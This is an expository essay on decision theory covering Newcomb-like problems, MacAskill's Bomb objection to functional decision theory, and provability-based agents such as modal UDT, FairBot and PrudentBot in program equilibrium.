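Answers also differ between groups of people who study decision theory. Among professional philosophers in the 2020 survey, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports a 2012 survey of the LessWrong forum in which 61.4% chose one box and 6.6% chose both, with the rest unsure, confused or silent. About 90% of those who picked an option were one-boxers. If people acted as they told the survey they would, a predictor that knew only that a player read LessWrong could guess "one box" and expect to be right about nine times in ten. A trait-based predictor can therefore succeed even against people who have thought hard about the problem, when those who discuss it in the same places tend to reach the same answer.

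### Does the rule hide the assumption in a probability?

A critic may feel that this doesn't answer the original complaint that FDT's supporters assume a dependence Newcomb's problem doesn't mention. The player now assumes a probability of that dependence, which the problem doesn't mention either. With a million dollars at stake, almost any probability will produce the answer FDT's supporters wanted.

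The natural reply is that every decision under uncertainty depends on credences that the situation does not supply. Stern discusses the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 considered the hypothesis that a genetic condition explained the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. A smoker who thought Fisher's hypothesis 95% likely would still have had to consider the 5% chance that it was false. If smoking was worth $1,000 to her, cancer would cost her $1,000,000, and smoking, if harmful, raised her risk by ten percentage points, then under CDT she should stop unless she was at least 99% sure that smoking was harmless. CDT's advice depends on her credence, but nobody would conclude that the theory contains a hidden assumption about tobacco.

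This reply works well for hypotheses such as "it simulated me" and "it read my passport", because they are claims about what the predictor did, evidence bears on them, and she rarely needs an exact probability. It works less well when the predictor has seen only her promises and tips, because FDT has no rule for telling whether that prediction depends on her procedure. She could assign a 5% probability to its depending on her procedure, but it would still be unclear what she is 5% confident in.

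The rule also does not protect an agent who chooses *q* badly. Sjölander distinguishes an agent's subjective model of her situation from the objective structure that determines how well she does, and objects that decision theorists often blur the two. An agent who follows the rule perfectly with a *q* of 60% will still lose money whenever she meets a predictor offering $2,000 if all such predictors read passports.

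The low threshold also has an awkward consequence for FDT's treatment of the smoking lesion, where the prizes are the same. If an agent gave even a 0.2% probability to her chance of escaping cancer depending on her decision procedure as strongly as a good predictor's guess does, FDT would advise her not to smoke. The story rules this out by stating what causes the cancer. Outside the story, FDT's different verdicts on the two cases require her to be more than 99.8% sure that the cancer does not depend on her decision procedure in this way, but less sure of the same thing about the prediction. Such confidence is reasonable about genes and tumours, which have no obvious way of responding to a person's reasoning, but harder to justify about a predictor whose job is to anticipate her.

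### When the predictor may not have moved yet

In Newcomb's problem, the player knows that the prediction came before her choice, but in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) she does not. The predictor may have already predicted her choice and either put the million in the opaque box or left it empty. Or it may be waiting to see what she chooses, and will put the million in only if she takes just that box. In situations like hers, the predictor moves first about half the time.

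CDT can handle the case so far. If the predictor is waiting, taking one box causes the million to be there. If there is a 50% chance that the predictor is waiting, the expected value of one-boxing is ½ × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,000 higher than that of two-boxing.

Bostrom then adds a Metapredictor, which has an excellent record of predicting both the predictor and the player. It tells the player that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

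A follower of CDT now keeps changing her mind. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think that the predictor is waiting, so she should take one. If she expects to take one, she should think that the box is already full or empty, so she should take both. Her reasoning is stable only when she is 99.9% sure that she will take one box. She then thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the predictor is waiting, so the expected causal benefit of one-boxing is 0.1% of $1 million, or $1,000. This equals the visible money, so CDT rates the two acts equally.

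EDT simply recommends one box, since one-boxers nearly always find the million and two-boxers, by the Metapredictor's announcement, find nothing. FDT reaches the same answer by a different route. Suppose that the player's procedure has no influence on when the predictor moves, though it does affect which announcement she hears. She can compare a procedure that takes one box whatever the Metapredictor announces with one that always takes both. When the predictor waits, the one-boxing procedure gets the million for certain. When it moves first, that procedure raises the chance of a full box by *q*(2*p* − 1). Its total advantage is

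½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × *q*(2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is $499,000 even if *q* is zero. Uncertainty about timing is uncertainty about whether the link between choice and money is causal, and FDT counts the link in both cases. It only needs *q* for the half in which the predictor has gone first.

### Uncertainty about which decision theory is right

A player could know exactly how the predictor works and still be unsure what to do, because she is unsure whether EDT, CDT or FDT is correct. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) explores the idea that she should also take this uncertainty into account. She would calculate each act's expected value under each theory, weight the results by her credence in the theories, and choose the act with the highest total.

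Suppose she gives EDT credence *c* and CDT the remaining 1 − *c*. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing according to EDT and $1,000 less according to CDT. Hedging therefore favours one-boxing when *c* × $979,000 is more than (1 − *c*) × $1,000. This happens when *c* is above about 0.1%, the same threshold as for *q*. The algebra is the same, but *c* is a credence about what makes a choice rational, whereas *q* is about what the predictor did.

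An agent may need to account for her uncertainty about both the right decision theory and the predictor's method. Suppose she has 10% credence in FDT and 90% in CDT, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the prediction tracks her decision procedure. One-boxing then gains her 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980 in weighted expected value and costs $1,000, so she should take both boxes, by a narrow margin. If she thought the chance of tracking was 2%, she should take only one.

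The main evidence that people hedge is that their intuitions change with the stakes. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, gives two examples. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease and the visible box holds a stick of gum. Leaving the gum seems obviously right. In the second, the opaque box may hold a million doses and a stick of gum, and the visible box holds another million doses. Here, taking both boxes seems obviously right. EDT favours one box in each case if the predictor is reliable enough, and CDT favours both boxes in each, so neither theory alone accounts for both reactions. The paper also reports a study in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake for EDT.

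But uncertainty about the predictor would produce the same pattern. Someone certain of FDT but unsure of the method would leave the gum at almost any *q*, and would take the second million doses unless she were practically certain of an almost perfect tracking prediction. To tell which uncertainty is responsible, an experimenter would have to explain to people how the predictor works and check whether the size of the prizes still affects their choices.

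MacAskill argues in favour of CDT that if a tiny credence in EDT is enough to justify one-boxing, then the intuition that one should take one box is no sign that EDT is probably true. *The Evidentialist's Wager* uses the same premise to work out what to do. Suppose an altruist faces one box that holds one dose of a cure and another that may hold ten, with a 99% accurate predictor. The choice matters 8.8 times as much according to EDT as according to CDT, which isn't enough to make her one-box if she has only 1% credence in EDT. But the future may contain enormous numbers of people who reason somewhat as she does and face similar choices. According to EDT, her one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too, while according to CDT they are irrelevant. If her one-boxing raised the probability that each of them would one-box by one percentage point, 1,025 of them would be enough to make her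 one-box.

MacAskill and colleagues say that the argument works equally well for someone torn between CDT and FDT. But it needs more care there, because under FDT distant people, like the readers of Demski's fairy tale, count only if they share the agent's decision procedure. That leaves fewer people, though perhaps still more than enough, and estimating their number raises the same difficulties as estimating *q*.

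It is uncertain whether an agent should hedge in this way. If she can be unsure which decision theory is right, she can also be unsure how to weigh the theories against each other, then unsure how to settle that question, and so on indefinitely. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this regress as a major unsolved problem. One rival view is that she should follow the theory she finds most likely to be right.

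The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in how much an agent should pay to remove them. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory, at a price of $5. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, both without buying the book, since each already treats its own advice as correct. Only someone who hedges between theories has a reason to buy it. But a follower of FDT would buy information about the predictor on her own theory's advice. If she thought there was a 1% chance of tracking, she would one-box without the information. Learning that the predictor had used a trait would let her take the extra $1,000, so she should pay up to $990 to find out.

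## What if it is unclear which situation the predictor considered?

A player may know that the predictor simulated her but not what the simulated player saw. This makes no difference in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where nothing the player can see depends on the prediction. But if the real situation contains a clue about the prediction, it matters whether the simulated player saw the clue too.

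Bomb, MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, contains two such clues. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and put nothing there if it predicted Left. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

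The theories' recommendations depend on the direction of the predictor's rule. If it put the bomb in Left when it predicted Left, every theory would recommend paying the $100. With MacAskill's rule, CDT and EDT recommend Right, because the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. FDT's reasoning is that if her procedure had returned "Left", it would have done so in the simulation too, and there would be no bomb.

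### What the two policies cost

Suppose that the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note. Let *D* be the sum of money that would be as bad for her to lose as burning to death. Compare two policies that both take Left when it is empty but respond differently to a bomb:

- Left on seeing a bomb: she nearly always finds Left empty and pays nothing, but one time in 10²⁴ she burns. Her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × *D*.
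- Right on seeing a bomb: she nearly always finds the bomb and pays. Her expected loss is just under $100.

Taking Left is the better policy if *D* is less than $10²⁶, or roughly a trillion years of the world's economic output. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a higher *D* would turn down a hundred quadrillion dollars to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of burning to death.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique suspects that tiny chances of a horrible death confuse people regardless of their views on predictors. Most people would not press a button that paid $100 and had a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps raising the error rate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left even on seeing the fine costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $99. This version is less frightening,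 but an agent who sees the fine in Left must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100, and FDT recommends losing the $1,000.

### What did the simulated agent see?

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. The predictor could not copy the real situation, because it had not yet decided whether to put a bomb in Left or what to write in the note. It might have shown her two empty boxes, or the bomb and the note that it would use if she chose Right.

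If the simulated agent saw two empty boxes and no note, taking Left when it is empty and Right when there is a bomb does better than both policies above. The simulated agent takes Left, so the predictor leaves that box empty and the real agent takes it for free. If the predictor makes a mistake, the real agent sees the bomb and pays $100, so her expected loss is 10⁻²² dollars. On this reading, Bomb is no objection to policy theories. As the commenter who pointed out the ambiguity notes, UDT agrees with the intuitive answer, which is to take Right on seeing the bomb.

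If the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note, this policy no longer works. An agent who would take Right on seeing a bomb will nearly always find one. MacAskill needs this reading, because only here does the best policy conflict with the act that looks best now. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls the original underspecified and rewrites it to remove the doubt. In the new version, the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and the story doesn't mention a simulation. (It also replaces the $100 with hours of cleaning up glitter.)

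On this reading, the predictor may have to show the simulated agent a bomb that will never exist. Soto, in a passage quoted in a discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, explains that this is not contradictory. A predictor can feed someone's algorithm false observations and see how it reacts. False mathematical claims are harder to use. If the predictor tells the simulated agent that some digit of pi is even, she may calculate the digit, find that it is odd and conclude that she is in a simulation.

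The real agent may not know what the simulated one saw. Suppose she thinks it saw either the bomb and the note, with probability *w*, or two empty boxes. A policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb saves her $100 only if the simulated agent saw the bomb, so it saves *w* × $100 on average. It kills her with probability 10⁻²⁴ in either case. So Left is better if *D* is less than *w* × $10²⁶. Even if *w* is only 1%, the limit is $10²⁴, so this uncertainty gives her little reason to take Right.

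She has a much better reason to take Right if she doubts the story. Perhaps the predictor put a bomb in Left for everyone. If *D* is $1 billion, a one in ten million chance of this is enough to make Right the better policy, and it would be hard to put the chance any lower for a stranger said to have a 10⁻²⁴ failure rate. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also grants that anyone who really faced the bomb should rethink her assumptions and wonder if she had gone crazy. FDT would therefore probably tell a real person to take Right. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, but the conflict depends on that stipulation.

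### Predicting an act or predicting a rule

A further problem is that if the note accurately reports what the predictor expects the agent to do, she can prove the predictor wrong by doing the opposite.

A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) counts eight policies for the agent, who might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right, and could choose Left or Right in each case. Under some of these policies, she does the opposite of whatever the note predicts. Any note that accurately reports the prediction would then make the prediction fail, so a predictor with a 10⁻²⁴ failure rate can almost never leave her one. The commenter concludes that once notes are possible, FDT recommends Right in almost every version of the story. This conclusion is too broad because the answer depends on why notes appear. If the predictor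 considered how she would respond to this particular note, the earlier calculation still favours Left.

MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with transparent boxes, where a player who takes one box only when the million is missing will falsify any prediction of her act. The table applies their point to Bomb, assuming that the predictor tries to predict which box the agent will actually take:

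| Policy | If it predicts Left and leaves Left empty | If it predicts Right and puts a bomb in Left |
|---|---|---|
| Left either way | Correct | Wrong |
| Right either way | Wrong | Correct |
| Left if empty, Right if bomb | Correct | Correct |
| Right if empty, Left if bomb | Wrong | Wrong |

No predictor can be accurate about an agent with the policy in the last row, so the story is contradictory if she has it. With the policy in the third row, either prediction would come true, so the predictor could put a bomb in Left for every agent with this policy and still have a perfect record. Its failure rate therefore does not determine whether the policy costs her nothing or $100, and nobody can rank the four policies without knowing that cost.

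MacDermott and colleagues point out that the contradiction isn't fundamentally about causation. Even the purely statistical claim that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers becomes false if players do the opposite of what they see predicted. In a graph, the act and the prediction would influence each other, forming a loop, which a Bayes net cannot contain.

Meacham avoids the problem by banning policies that falsify predictions. MacDermott and colleagues instead recommend that predictions depend on the agent's decision rule, for instance on what she would do if she saw a bomb. A predictor can be right about what she would do under all four policies, even if she never sees a bomb. An agent who takes Right if Left is empty and Left if Left contains a bomb will then find Left empty and needlessly pay $100. Her policy is bad but consistent with the story.

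A well-defined version of Bomb must therefore specify which observation the predictor considered and apply the predictor's failure rate to the agent's response to that observation. In MacAskill's version, the predictor's note gives only its prediction, which was Right.

### Could she be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the agent knows she will burn. The real and simulated agents see the same things, so she can't tell which of them she is. If she could, the two might choose differently, and the prediction would no longer track her decision.

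The post compares the agent in Bomb to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking her whether to take it if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because she can't know that it did. Similarly, if the agent in Bomb is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100.

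Versions of this idea predate FDT. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal uses it to answer the argument about a friend who can see into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. If the player is in a simulation, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise her to take one box.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that a reliable predictor would need a simulation of the player so detailed that it amounted to another copy of her, because she could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend had an even number of letters.

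The possibility of being the simulation can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it gives a strange result in Bomb. Suppose that the simulated agent saw the bomb, that the agent follows CDT and that she cares only about what happens to the real agent. Her probability of being the simulation depends on what she is disposed to do:

- If she is disposed to take Left, the simulated agent always sees a bomb, but the real one sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases. On seeing one, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation. If she took Right in the simulation, the predictor would put a bomb in Left, and the real agent, who is disposed to take Left, would burn. So she should take Left.
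- If she is disposed to take Right, both agents see a bomb. She is as likely to be one as the other. Left would save the real agent $100 in either case but carries a 50% risk of burning, so she should take Right if *D* is more than $200.

CDT therefore endorses whichever disposition she already has (as long as *D* is more than $200). A commenter on MacAskill's critique says that the agent should take Left because she is "almost certainly a simulation", but only an agent who would take Left is almost certainly a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* explains that when a problem's predictions all come from exact copies, CDT can always endorse the policy that is best by the prior in this way. But CDT may also endorse other policies, so the thought that she might be simulated cannot by itself persuade an agent who takes Right to change.

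Bentham's Bulldog raises two objections. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the agent knows she isn't the simulation. Second, a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real agent.

The commenter who asked what the simulated agent saw develops the second objection. Suppose the agent cares about herself and not about her copies. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right unless she is certain that she is simulated. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so it cannot represent such preferences and in effect requires her to care about her copies.

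Another participant replied that even this agent, before opening her eyes, would want to commit to taking Left. The commenter answered that she had not made that commitment, and the participant agreed that Right would then be rational. The commenter thinks this is a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, but not for applying it to AI systems, whose designers need not build in such preferences.

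A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* imagines that the predictor carefully analysed the agent's brain and deduced what she would do. This makes the idea that she might be the simulation much less plausible, because she no longer has any particular reason to think that a simulated version of her exists. FDT still recommends Left, because the deduction would have come out differently if her procedure had. Another commenter correctly replies that FDT doesn't require her to believe in a simulation, since the calculation with *D* didn't include one. But in this version, FDT's supporters have to defend taking Left even when the agent knows that she is real.

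They could deny that such a version is possible. Neal's view that almost perfect prediction requires simulation is easier to believe at a failure rate of 10⁻²⁴ than at 1%. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that the agent might identify with a prediction even if it isn't literally a simulation, because anything certain to act as she does could count as a copy of her. The paper extends this idea to looser connections. In one example, the probability that an agent's twin cooperates rises along a certain curve, from 1/6 if the agent never cooperates to 5/6 if she always does. The agent can treat her twin as someone who runs three simulations of her and, with probability 5/6, does what most of them do.

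This makes CDT compatible with the best policy in many more cases, though not in some where the other party's behaviour changes abruptly with the agent's policy. But the paper chooses these beliefs to bring CDT into line with that policy, so they give an agent who doubts that she should follow it no independent reason to do so.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would give her, the principle requires her to choose the act that gives her the most. CDT and EDT satisfy it. FDT violates it in Bomb, where the agent can see exactly what each box will do to her. MacAskill expects the reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything empirical. He answers that an agent is certain of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover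 near-certainty.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left and denies that every decision theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs. Several commenters point out that Parfit's hitchhiker also violates this principle if she pays the driver once she is in the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay purely out of self-interest must therefore reject the principle, but someone who thinks she should pay out of gratitude can keep it, since gratitude changes what she gains by paying.

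Demski questions how MacAskill sets up the problem. He thinks every decision problem should come with "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario", which he calls its construction. The construction supplies the probabilities for judging a policy. Bomb's construction includes the simulation and its failure rate, and by those probabilities an agent who takes Left will almost never see a bomb. If MacAskill had said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. CDT and EDT treat this shorter problem the same as Bomb, but for FDT the two are radically different.

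Demski's demand to know how the agent came to face the bomb is useful because answering it also clarifies what the simulated agent saw. But it doesn't refute Guaranteed Payoffs. MacAskill can fully describe how the situation arises and still ask why the probabilities in that description should guide an agent who knows how things turned out.

Demski answers that objecting to Left because the agent burns is like criticizing a bet after it has lost, even though the odds were a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly compares the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But unlike the gambler and the passengers, who can no longer back out, the agent can still take Right. A critic can therefore agree that Left was the better policy to have and still say that she should now abandon it.

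The same commenter gives another example that doesn't have this weakness. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, with $2 to win and $1 to lose. She can refuse to pay if she loses, but the predictor will pay her winnings only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. A policy of paying is worth 50 cents on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should refuse once she has lost, even though an agent known to follow that principle could never collect any winnings.

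Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which FDT's supporters cannot blame the bad outcome on a rare mistake by the predictor. Everyone is asleep. A predictor simulates the agent to predict whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no further benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time, and wakes her only if it predicts that she would. If waking is worth *W* to her and cutting off the leg reduces that value by *L*, the policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (*W* − *L*) and the policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × *W*. Cutting is therefore the better policy if *L* is less than about 99.9% of *W*. An agent who follows FDT in Bomb almost never has to burn, but here she will almost certainly wake up and have to cut off her leg thirty years later.

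## Can the link between choice and prediction be proved when the predictor's program is known?

FDT needs someone to supply a graph of what depends on what. If the player is a computer program that can read all the code in its world, including the predictor's and its own, it may instead be able to prove from that code how the money depends on its choice.

### Searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, worked out a version of UDT for such a player in the 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea developed with Nesov. The world is a program, U, that returns a payoff. The agent is a smaller program, A, that U runs. Newcomb's problem then has three steps:

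1. Put $1,000 in the visible box.
2. Run A. If it returns "one box", put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise leave that box empty.
3. Run A again. If it returns "one box", pay out the opaque box. Otherwise pay out both.

The first run of A is the prediction and the second is the choice. For each act, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if A returns this act, U returns this payoff". It then takes the act with the highest payoff. (To keep the search from running forever, Slepnev gives the agent an imaginary device, a halting oracle, that can tell it whether a statement is provable.)

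The proofs are easy here. A returns the same answer both times, so "one box" implies $1,000,000 and "both boxes" implies $1,000. These implications follow from the code of U without any knowledge of how A works, so the agent takes one box.

If step 2 is changed so that U fills the opaque box when the player's passport is Scottish, and the passport is Scottish, then "one box" still implies $1,000,000, but "both boxes" now implies $1,001,000. The same agent therefore takes both boxes, without having to be told which correlations to count.

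### Proofs that mislead

In these proofs, "if" has its formal-logic meaning, so "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. The agent will return only one act, so "if the agent returns a different act, then Q" is true however absurd Q is. If the agent can prove such a statement, it may act on it.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can go wrong when an agent simply chooses between $5 and $10. The explanation depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, which allows PA to express claims about what PA can prove. Löb's theorem is about claims of this kind:

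*If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.*

This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA will accept "if P is provable, then P" for every P, but PA can prove this only when it can also prove P. For example, if PA is consistent, it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". A standard result called the diagonal lemma guarantees that PA has such a sentence.

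1. Suppose that L is provable. PA can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
2. So if L is provable, P is provable. By assumption, PA proves "if P is provable, then P", so if L is provable, P is true.
3. PA can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P". But that is L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 1, so is P.

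Return to the agent choosing between $5 and $10. Suppose it knows that if there is a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0", it will find that proof before any other about the $10. Benson-Tilsen's argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is provable too.
3. The agent finds that proof first, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
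4. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, it takes the $5.
5. PA can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. It does.

Every proof here is valid. The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent acted on it and left the $10 behind.

This can also happen by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post, supposes that the program needs a long computation before it pays out the $10. A non-spurious proof that the $10 is better has to work through that computation, while a spurious proof for the $5 can skip it. An agent that starts with whichever act seems likely to have the shorter proof could then find the spurious proof first.

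Nesov proposed a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some act. If so, it takes that act immediately. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so if PA proves only truths, no such proof exists and no spurious statement can follow from one.

Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this simple kind, if they know their own search order, can be sure of the best payoff only by playing chicken or doing something equivalent, such as looking first for a proof of the best possible payoff for each act. But he finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

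Modal UDT gets the same protection without a separate rule. It uses provability logic, a formal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017; cousin_it is Slepnev's username) describes a version in which the agent collects every provable statement that links an act to an outcome, then picks the act linked to the best outcome.

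Spurious proofs can no longer make the agent choose badly. Suppose a proof linked some act to an outcome better than any the agent could really get. The agent would take the act with the best proven outcome, which would make the "if" part of the proven statement true. If PA proves only truths, the agent would then get that outcome, which contradicts the supposition. A spurious proof can still link an act to too low an outcome, such as $0 for taking the $10. But the agent also has the genuine proof that taking the $10 yields $10, and it uses the higher figure.

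In Newcomb's problem, modal UDT therefore finds no proof that any act pays $1,001,000. It does find a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

### Two programs that read each other

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that read each other's code can each be both player and predictor. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

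In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) analyses this as a game in which the players choose programs. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of the Howard–McAfee program get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the two copies are in program equilibrium.

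This kind of cooperation is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the programs will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one of them, or writes one in Python and the other in C++. A program could instead run its opponent to see what the opponent does, but if both do this, neither will finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

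Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and without hints, all of them got it wrong at first.

The two FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to Slepnev. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

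1. From the code of the second FairBot, if A is provable, then B. From the code of the first, if B is provable, then A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
4. PA can prove step 3, because it follows from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

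The two programs don't have to be identical. They can be written in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can reproduce this argument. A player who replaces one FairBot with a program that defects will get 1 instead of 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same Löbian argument to derive the equilibrium.

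The result depends on what the programs search for. A program could instead defect if it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. Two of these programs will defect against each other, even though cooperating by default makes them sound friendlier than FairBot, because the five steps work just as well with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore design PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

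The second proof needs a slightly stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. Ruling out such a proof requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore adds PA's consistency as an axiom for this part of the search.

PrudentBot's extra test draws a distinction like the one between the simulator and the passport reader. An unconditional cooperator does the same thing whatever program it meets, just as the passport reader fills the box for a Scot whatever she decides. Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting such an opponent need not be mean. They describe someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a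 prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends for that reason.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program one can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also warn that their set-up is artificial, since the programs exchange code with perfect reliability and the proofs could take impossibly long to find.

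Critch (*Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019) deals with part of this problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Each program searches only for proofs up to a set number of characters. Two FairBots cooperate if their limits are high enough, but defect if the limits are too low to complete any proof. The result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates, provided the permitted proof length grows fast enough with the length of the opponent's code.

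Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that doesn't use proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the others copy it. If the probability of cooperating outright is 10%, this takes ten runs on average. An opponent that always defects gets a payoff of 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and a proof-searching FairBot also cooperate with each other.

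### When the agent can run the predictor

In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power makes an agent poorer. The predictor reasons from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without running the agent's program. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor's whole program.

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns what it predicted.
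2. The prediction is now a fixed fact in the agent's calculations. Whichever act it considers, the opaque box has the same contents.
3. Taking both boxes therefore pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. It would do so whatever it had learned in step 1.
4. The predictor can work this out without running the agent. It predicts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent gets $1,000.

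UDT was meant to prevent this. It leaves the thousand behind even when it can see the million, because it chooses a policy before making any observations. But the predictor's output is the result of a computation, and when ordinary UDT ranks policies, it takes as given all the mathematics it can work out. An agent that runs the predictor therefore gets the same information as it would by looking into a transparent box, but choosing a policy before observing doesn't protect it from acting on that information.

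*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* works out two cases for agents that use modal UDT. In the first, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor and can prove that the predictor will be right. From this, it can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one. In the second, the predictor has the stronger axioms. It proves that the agent will take both boxes whichever prediction it makes, and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets only $1,000, though one could defend its choice because it has no proof that the predictor's reasoning is sound.

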